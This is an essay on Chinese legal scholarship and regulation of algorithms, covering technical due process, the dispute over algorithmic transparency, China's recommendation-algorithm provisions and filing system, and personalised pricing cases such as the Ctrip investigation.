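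The third remedy is to state openly how much each value counts. Ji wants lawyers to work out "meta-rules" that determine which principle prevails. One example is a rule for estoppel, the principle that people may not go back on what they led others to rely on. A court should apply estoppel if the person who relied on the statement would otherwise lose more than the other side would lose by being held to it. Ji also reproduces the German jurist Gerhard Struck's catalogue of 64 legal maxims as material for such rules.

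Ji draws for the arithmetic on the Japanese scholar Hirata Hayato, who treats a legal value judgment as a function with fairness, impartiality, speed and economy as separate measures. Suppose, with invented scores, that holding a hearing rates 9 for fairness and 3 for speed, while deciding on the papers rates 6 and 8. If fairness has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, the hearing scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If the weights are equal, deciding on the papers scores higher, by 7 to 6. A judge who balances fairness and speed silently also chooses weights, but nobody can see them. If the judge writes them down, the losing party can challenge them specifically.

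Somebody still has to choose the weights, and Ji's proposal for doing so is flawed. He suggests deriving them from how often lawyers and judgments cite a principle and how often it appears in the media and in online opinion. Struck's list includes the maxim that doubts favour the defendant. Defendants need that protection most when the public is angry with them, but the maxim is likely to be least popular then, so counting mentions would weaken it. Anyone able to organise an online campaign could also influence how courts weigh the law.

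### Technical due process and one hypothetical fine

Outside the courts, Ji relies on procedure. He describes due process as the institutions that let people argue under conditions of freedom and equality, and says that a computer program is not such an institution. But procedural law now often has to be converted into code before it has any effect, so somebody has to control the conversion. Ji calls this control technical due process. He cites the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, who published "Technological Due Process" in 2008.

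In 2023, Ji extended his charge of "algorithmic dictatorship" to preventive agencies, which are harder to limit through procedure than courts are. A court considers a past act, which the person can dispute, but a preventive agency may act on a forecast before there is anything to dispute.

Ji presents technical due process as a list of questions and does not work through a case. As a hypothetical example, suppose Ms Lin moves her van into a bus lane to let an ambulance pass. A city camera photographs the van, software reads the number plate, and a fine of 200 yuan reaches her phone eleven minutes later.

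- Who wrote the code? A contractor's programmer turned the bus-lane rule into a test of position and time. The traffic rules require drivers to make way for ambulances, but the test has no such exception, so the programmer has in effect changed the law.
- Who controls the authors? The police bought the system and should answer for it. They can do so only if the contract allows their lawyers to inspect the test and order changes. Otherwise Lin falls into the blind spot that Wang describes.
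- Did anyone justify the code beforehand, and can anyone correct it afterwards? The police could have tried the test on old footage that included ambulances. Now Lin needs to send her own video to a person with the power to cancel the fine. That person should also have the test changed, or the next driver will have to make the same complaint.
- What do the intermediaries owe? Ji asks this about internet service providers. The company whose app delivered the fine should show Lin the photograph and the way to object, and should not lower her credit score on its own account.
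- What limits the surveillance? The police need one picture to prove the offence. They don't need a searchable record of everywhere the van went that month, and a rule should say how long they may keep the images and who may search them.

Chinese law already imposes some of these limits. Under Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, monitoring equipment must pass a legal and technical review, and its locations must be public. The agency must check the records before using them as evidence, inform the person promptly and make it easy to reply. But *自动化行政的技术性正当程序规制研究* (a study of technical due process in automated administration) argues that automation leaves the rights to reply, to reasons and to a hearing suspended. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (on the legal risks of digital regulation), therefore wants the systems to tell people their rights and to include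 a point at which the agency must hear them. Zhang would also let people refuse an automated decision. Scholars have not agreed on a model, and Liu Qichuan (2026), in *The Limits of Protection for Procedural Rights in Automated Administration*, sees an urgent need to rebuild the theory.

Tang Anran (2025) argues that a machine-learning system lays down a general rule as it decides individual cases, because it treats everyone with the same features alike. A hearing addresses only the individual decision. Lin can show that she made way for an ambulance, but if road markings force every van into the bus lane at that corner, every driver could get a fair hearing and still lose. Tang wants to revive substantive due process, which examines whether the rule itself is lawful and whether it fairly balances official power and private rights. Ji's question about prior justification leaves room for such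 a review, but he does not give a standard for judging the code.

In *Interactive Relationship and Law in the Metaverse*, Ji (2025) expects code and smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, to serve as "dual interfaces" between cyberspace and the society outside it. Code here is a passage between two legal orders, whereas the earlier work mostly treated it as something for law to restrain. This role also makes the timing of procedure more important. If a smart contract had taken the 200 yuan from Lin's account at once, she would have had to argue for its return, so the interface needs a delay long enough for an objection.

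### The dispute over transparency

The 2025 article's references include a sharp Chinese criticism of transparency, Shen Weiwei's *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency", 2019). Shen uses "transparency" narrowly, to mean a duty to disclose source code, input data and results as a form of prior regulation, and argues that this duty is often neither feasible nor necessary.

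Algorithmic transparency is often not feasible because disclosure can defeat the algorithm's purpose. Google once published the criteria behind its PageRank ranking, and content farms and phishing sites used them to push their pages up the results, until Google closed the system again. A terrorist could study the rule an airport uses to select passengers for extra checks. In other cases, disclosure could expose trade secrets or personal data. Shen makes an exception for voting machines, because a voter who knows how the machine counts cannot use that knowledge to change the count.

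Shen's argument that transparency is not necessary starts from the difference between seeing an algorithm and understanding it. Most judges can't read code. Engineers can, but they cannot always predict how the parts of a large system will interact, and a system that keeps learning may have changed a day after disclosure. The engineers who built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, were ordinary amateurs at the game and could not have explained every move it made. A company can also hide the important part of a disclosure among masses of irrelevant material. Faults can go unnoticed even in readable code, as the Heartbleed security flaw did for two years in open-source software.

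Shen also cites Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom the COMPAS program rated as likely to reoffend. Shen argues that however open the program was, Loomis could still doubt whether the published rule had produced his score. This is a strong point about proof, but the case is awkward for Shen because Loomis also complained that the maker's trade secrets prevented him from testing the score's accuracy.

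Shen prefers to assign responsibility after the harm. When people used file-sharing programs to copy music and films, American courts first looked at whether a service had a central server. By the *Grokster* case of 2005, they were asking whether the company had contributed to infringement, and the presence of a central server no longer decided the case. This approach worked because record companies and film studios knew who had harmed them and could afford to sue. But Lin might not know that software had fined her, and no lawyer would take her case over 200 yuan.

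An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("The layers of algorithmic transparency"), answers that Shen treats transparency only as a tool, and therefore as replaceable. An thinks transparency is also valuable in itself, because people who understand how a system treats them can adapt to it, choose rationally and trust it for good reason. Openness also restrains those who control the system. After the press reported that the delivery company Meituan was setting times for its riders that put them under pressure and endangered traffic, Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its image, although An thinks legal liability would have been hard to establish.

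Shen and An draw opposite lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Shen takes them as proof that transparency cannot prevent failure, since software behaves unpredictably in changing conditions. An points out that the pilots' manual did not mention the automatic system. An has the stronger argument, but only on the narrow point that the pilots needed to know that the system existed and what it did. Source code would not have helped them.

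An also disputes the claim that black-box algorithms must remain opaque. People can follow many common models, such as simple decision trees, and researchers can test the others, for instance by changing one item in a rejected credit application to see whether the decision changes. Some methods build a simple model that imitates the complicated one. These need more caution than An gives them, because a clear explanation of the simple model may not be true of the original.

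In the legal part of the defence, An concedes a good deal to Shen. Publishing source code and choosing readable models would be soft duties, which a company could decline if it explained why. The law would fix the steps and deadlines for individual explanations, audits and the registration of algorithms, but leave their technical content flexible. Only the duty to tell people that an algorithm is deciding about them would be rigid, since it costs little and reveals no secrets.

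Shen's objection leaves most of Ji's proposal intact, because the proposal never depended on publishing code. Lin's case required a responsible author, a person able to cancel the fine and a notice she could understand. Shen even names due process among the tools lawyers should apply to algorithms. However, the objection weakens prior justification, because a test before launch reveals little about a system that keeps learning. Such a system would need repeated tests, and Ji does not discuss the resources they would take.

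Shen's solution depends in one respect on Ji's. Shen mentions cryptographic commitments, in which an agency fixes its rule in advance and publishes a code derived from the rule that does not reveal it. A court can later inspect the rule and use the code to check that it has not changed. A further technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a decision followed the rule without disclosing it. This would answer the doubt Shen raises about Loomis's score, but only if the agency had published the code before the decision. Because later accountability depends on this earlier step, Ji should have demanded both prior justification and later correction, not a choice between them.

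### Who could hold the state to it

An can rely on product liability and the possible loss of customers to restrain a company, but the traffic police have no customers to lose. An therefore proposes that if an agency imposes an automated fine without disclosing that an algorithm decided it, the person fined may ask the agency, its superior or a court to revoke it. The person could then demand a human decision or a transparent algorithm. An argues that administrative law already permits this, which makes it the most practical suggestion in the debate.

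Its reach is limited, however, because revoking one fine leaves the software running. Chinese courts can set aside an individual administrative decision, but they cannot annul the general rule behind it. If the rule is in a lower-ranking official document, they can refuse to rely on it and recommend a change. It is unclear whether a camera's settings count as such a document, so there is no obvious procedure for the review Tang wants. The judges who would have to rule against an agency also work under the close supervision that Fan describes.

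Ji suggests building fair procedures into AI systems and having different systems check one another. This could catch errors, but it would not restrain a government that controlled all the systems, and Ji names no independent body to run a second system. He leaves open whether the digital rule of law can restrain the Algorithmic Leviathan.

Ji argues that procedures need a basic consensus about values, a kind of contract, and he saw one in the Global Digital Compact that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed. The compact was to rest on human rights, include an advisory mechanism on digital rights and make platforms more accountable. Ji calls it a possible new social contract against the Leviathan. But unlike Hobbes's contract, which was an agreement among the people, the compact was negotiated by governments, which are among the powers it is supposed to restrain.

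Ji wrote before the summit that was to approve the compact. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, without making it legally binding. In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies the compact had called for, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They assess evidence and exchange views, but neither hears complaints from individuals against a government.

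## China's recommendation rules and algorithm filing, read against Ji's analysis

Unlike the UN compact, China's rules on recommendation algorithms bind the companies they cover and give individuals somewhere to complain. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 August 2021. The final version, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (the "recommendation provisions"), took effect on 1 March 2022. Ji appears to have published no direct comment on the draft, the final provisions or the filing system, and *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* describes the turn against platforms in 2020 but mentions none of the three. Any judgement of the rules by his criteria is therefore an inference from his work, and he might disagree with it.

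According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Communist Party's long-standing concern about what people create and spread online first prompted the rules, although academics, journalists, technologists and the platforms' own policy researchers also influenced them. Platforms must now protect users from addiction and unfair prices, but they must also "uphold mainstream value orientations" (Article 6) and display content that fits them on front pages and in lists of trending searches (Article 11). By Ji's standards, the state is both limiting the platforms' algorithmic power and using some of it.

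### From the draft to the final text

The provisions govern the use of algorithms to provide information to users online. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. The draft put only the CAC in charge, but the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator later joined it, and all four issued the final text. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, list the added regulators among the main changes, along with new articles on fake news, unfair competition and the needs of older users. They also note that the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

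The draft was stricter in other places too, as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) shows. It required platforms to make their search and ranking rules more transparent and understandable, whereas the final text only encourages them to. It specifically prohibited using algorithms for self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products. The final text forbids monopolistic conduct in general. The draft also let users correct the tags that a platform attaches to them, but under the final text they can only choose or delete tags.

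The most important change for Ji's analysis concerns explanations. Under the draft, users who believed an algorithm had greatly affected their rights could demand an explanation and a remedy from the company. Under the final Article 17, a company whose algorithm has such an effect must give an explanation and bear liability "according to the law". The user's belief no longer triggers the duty, so the company is the first to judge whether the effect was large enough.

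The right to an explanation remains in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Individuals can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. But a shop that a platform ranks by sales and delivery times may find this right hard to use, because those data describe a business rather than a person.

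Some changes from the draft help users. A new Article 30 lets anyone report a violation to the authorities, who must deal with it promptly. The maximum fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, though it still applies only if the company refuses to correct the fault or the circumstances are serious. The authorities can also order a company to suspend updates, which would hurt a news or video app far more than the fine.

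### The off switch, workers and penalties

Companies must tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must also offer either an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, called the provisions a world first but discussed how hard they might be to put into practice.

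Letting shoppers turn off personalisation does little for sellers, even if the switch works perfectly. Shops are still ranked, and one on page five may well stay there. The provisions give sellers no equivalent switch.

Article 20 is devoted to delivery riders and other workers who receive jobs through an app. The draft mentioned a general duty to protect their interests. The final text specifies pay, rest and holidays, and requires companies to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and determine pay and working hours. Riders can therefore point to a specific interest, but the article gives them no say in how companies set delivery times.

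Article 20 also has no penalty of its own, and neither does Article 21, which bans unreasonable price discrimination. The provisions set fines for failures such as a missing notice, off switch or complaints channel. To penalize violations involving prices or working conditions, the authorities have to use other laws.

### How filing works

Algorithm filing is the duty of certain providers to register their algorithms with the CAC. It proceeds as follows:

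1. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The lawyers Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* (the first of a series on AI compliance), explain that this includes forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs. They advise companies to read the words broadly, because almost any service that offers information to the public might qualify.
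2. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
3. The national or local internet regulator checks that the papers are complete. It then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, or to refuse and explain why.
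4. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
5. It reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

Filing is not a licence, since an algorithm would run for eight weeks before it received a filing number if the company and the regulator both used all the time allowed.

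The filing system went online on 1 March 2022, and ordinary users can look up entries in it, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Article 24 lists the self-assessment report separately from the text for publication, so users see a description the company wrote for the public, which is less than the regulator sees.

The CAC published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Meituan. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* called this, as far as its author knew, the first time a major regulator had gained access to the algorithms behind the products in its jurisdiction. "Access" may be too strong a word, because Article 24 does not list source code, though its phrase "other such information" allows the CAC to ask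 for more than the listed items.

The filing requirement soon extended beyond recommendation algorithms. According to Sheehan, rules on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to make synthetic media such as deepfakes, amended the registry. Both the companies that supply deep synthesis technology and those that offer it to the public must now file. The 2023 measures on generative AI added chatbots and similar services.

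Filing for generative AI uses a form designed for narrower tools. A company can state what a video feed is designed to maximise, but a chatbot may give legal advice to one user and write a poem for the next, so a short account of its purpose does little to explain either answer. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a 2025 article on filing for generative AI, finds that the authorities do not fully perform their own filing duties and that the supporting rules are incomplete. It recommends clearer review standards, random inspections and a credit rating for the companies that file. Because this rating would be another score, a company with a low one would need to be given reasons and a chance to appeal, as Ji wants for citizens.

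### What filing gives the person affected

Suppose a regular customer of a travel app finds a hotel room for 620 yuan, while a friend sees the same room for 540. She looks up the app's filing number and finds a few lines on how the company recommends hotels, but they do not explain her price. Nobody has heard her objection, and the regulator's acceptance of the filing shows only that the papers were complete.

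Filing identifies a company responsible for the code, which answers one of Ji's questions about technical due process. It does little to answer his question about prior justification, because the company assesses itself and may file after launch. If the regulator refuses an incomplete filing, it must tell the company why within 30 working days, but the filing rules give the customer no similar right to reasons or a deadline.

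The other provisions are more useful to her. Article 22 requires the company to provide a complaints channel, state how long it will take to respond and report the result. Article 17 may entitle her to an explanation, and Article 30 allows her to complain to the authorities. But the company itself judges the first complaint, and Article 30 does not guarantee her a hearing or a refund.

Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (on the difficulties of the filing duty), criticises the system on other grounds. Scholars dispute the legal nature of filing, the limits of what companies must submit are unclear, and there is no proper mechanism for disclosing the information. Liu proposes treating filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an act by which an agency records something without changing anyone's rights, and defining its content and disclosure more precisely.

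This would stop filing from becoming an unofficial licence, and companies would welcome that. But users would find it harder to challenge the CAC for accepting a weak self-assessment, because acceptance would not count as a decision. Better disclosure would help researchers and journalists more than the hotel customer, who needs to know the reason for one price.

A large survey suggests that many users want the kind of review that filing lacks. For *算法悖论与制度因应* ("Algorithmic paradoxes and institutional responses"), Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) sent out 15 million questionnaires in December 2021 through the survey site Wenjuanxing and the payment app Alipay. They asked 27 questions about algorithms and six about the respondents, and received 6,941 valid responses, about one for every 2,160 questionnaires.

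About 56 per cent of respondents did not clearly know whether companies were using algorithms, and 65 per cent had little or no idea of what the algorithms did or why. Only 7 per cent thought companies owed them no explanation, while 54 per cent wanted a simple one and 38 per cent a detailed one. If they disagreed with a result, such as a credit score, 76 per cent wanted a person to check it.

Xu and Cheng call the gap between people's worries and their behaviour an "algorithmic paradox". About 80 per cent saw some risk to users' interests, but only 7 per cent wanted everyone to receive the same advertisements. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a person can enjoy good recommendations and still want a way to contest a bad score.

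The percentages may be skewed, because two thirds of the respondents were men and people with strong feelings about algorithms were probably more likely to answer. Xu and Cheng argue that the low response rate does not in itself bias the results and that they were mainly interested in people with real experience of algorithms. But that focus makes the survey less useful as a picture of all Chinese users. The survey also predates the provisions, so it can show what people wanted from the rules but not whether the rules worked.

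### Personalised prices and the Ctrip investigation

The practice the hotel customer complained about is popularly known in China as *dashuju shashu* ("using big data to fleece regulars"). Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* (on the changing regulation of personalised pricing), distinguishes this practice from dynamic pricing, such as when an airline changes its fares as demand changes. A company that personalises prices collects data about a customer, sorts the customer into a group and estimates the most that person would pay. It knows more about regular customers than about new ones, so regulars can end up paying more.

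In Xu and Cheng's survey, 26 per cent of respondents said they often saw different prices for the same thing, and 51 per cent said they occasionally did. The most common difference was between prices for new and existing customers. These figures include ordinary welcome offers, and customers who see two prices usually cannot tell whether an algorithm has estimated their willingness to pay. Respondents also disagreed about what was fair. Nearly 70 per cent accepted or were neutral about different prices for members, while 44 per cent objected to prices that depended on income.

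Economists often defend personalised prices by arguing that charging some people more lets a company charge others less. Jiao Haitao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* (on antitrust law and personalised pricing), accepts that this can happen and therefore wants antitrust authorities to examine cases one by one instead of banning the practice. Wang Xiaoye replies that nobody can check who gains when prices are secret, and that customers have a right to equal treatment even if total welfare rises.

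One of Wang Xiaoye's examples is ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that charged employers 99 dollars a month. In 2015 it tested prices from 19 to 399 dollars on new customers, and researchers from the University of Chicago then recommended a range of 249 to 399. Revenue in the second month was 84 per cent higher than under the old price. Some of the gain would have come from raising the price for all, because 99 dollars had been too low for almost everyone. The fact that nobody in the new range paid less than before is therefore weaker evidence against the economists than it seems.

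The same researchers calculated that personalised prices would be lower for more than 60 per cent of customers. Wang Xiaoye dismisses this as a model result, but the calculation does not contradict the experiment, because a personalised price can be above 99 dollars and still below the single price that would be best for the company.

Chinese law has moved towards judging price differences by whether consumers know about them. Article 21 of the recommendation provisions forbids "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices without defining it. The 2024 regulations under the consumer protection law, and rules on platform pricing issued in December 2025, forbid companies to set different prices for the same goods on equal terms without the consumer's knowledge. Wang Xiaoye sees this as part of an international shift from punishing harm afterwards to preventing it. New York, for example,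 has since November 2025 required a notice wherever an algorithm uses personal data to set a price.

The hotel customer would learn from a notice that the company had personalised her price, but not that her friend was paying 80 yuan less. Wang Xiaoye's most useful proposal is therefore that consumers should be able to learn what others pay, though it is also the most demanding. Xu and Cheng suggest that companies state the reason for each difference, such as a student discount, and let customers opt out. This is close to Ji's idea of fair procedure, but opting out helps the hotel customer only if she can book elsewhere on reasonable terms.

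Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* ("From consumer rights to personal information protection"), write that consumers have very seldom won lawsuits over personalised prices, even after the new laws. Lack of evidence may be one reason. Some companies now reportedly exclude regular customers from promotions instead of charging them more. Wen and Zhu would rather restrict the personal data that make personalised prices possible, so that customers would not have to prove a difference they cannot see.

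*算法孿生* ("Algorithmic twins"), an article from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes one of the rare customers to win. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang sided with a "diamond member" of Ctrip, China's large travel platform, after Ctrip charged the customer twice the hotel's actual price. This customer could compare the charge with the hotel's own price, which few customers can do. The article also warns that forcing companies to charge everyone the same price can backfire by encouraging tacit collusion. That seems plausible, because a single public price is easier for a rival's algorithm to track and match.

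In January 2026 the market regulator opened an investigation into Ctrip for suspected abuse of a dominant position. According to Wang Xiaoye, the investigation mainly concerns Ctrip's control over hotels' prices, including demands for the lowest price online, but it also touches on personalised pricing. The owner of more than ten guesthouse brands said Ctrip set or changed the prices for all of them. When travelling, the owner compares prices on two phones before booking.

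The Ctrip investigation deals with power over sellers, which the recommendation provisions barely cover. The regulator can demand records that no guest or guesthouse could obtain. The investigation also fits Ji's Legalist model of restraint from above. The guesthouse owner may benefit but does not control the case. The regulator must show that Ctrip is dominant before it can find an abuse, so a smaller platform could treat its sellers the same way without breaking that part of the law.

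### Algorithms used by the state

The recommendation provisions do not expressly exempt government agencies, but their terms do not suit most official software. The camera system in Ms Lin's case, for example, does not provide drivers with an online information service. A literal reading of Article 2 might include a health code, because an app shows people the result of an algorithm's decision. Even then, the agency would have to file only if the app could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and an app can keep someone at home with a red code without being able to do either.

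Zhang Qingbo has proposed separate safeguards for government algorithms, including audits, accuracy tests, human checks and records that make decisions traceable. These would have to come from administrative law. The recommendation provisions give the CAC no express power to impose such safeguards on the police. The police's own ministry is one of the four bodies that issued the provisions, and it helps enforce them.
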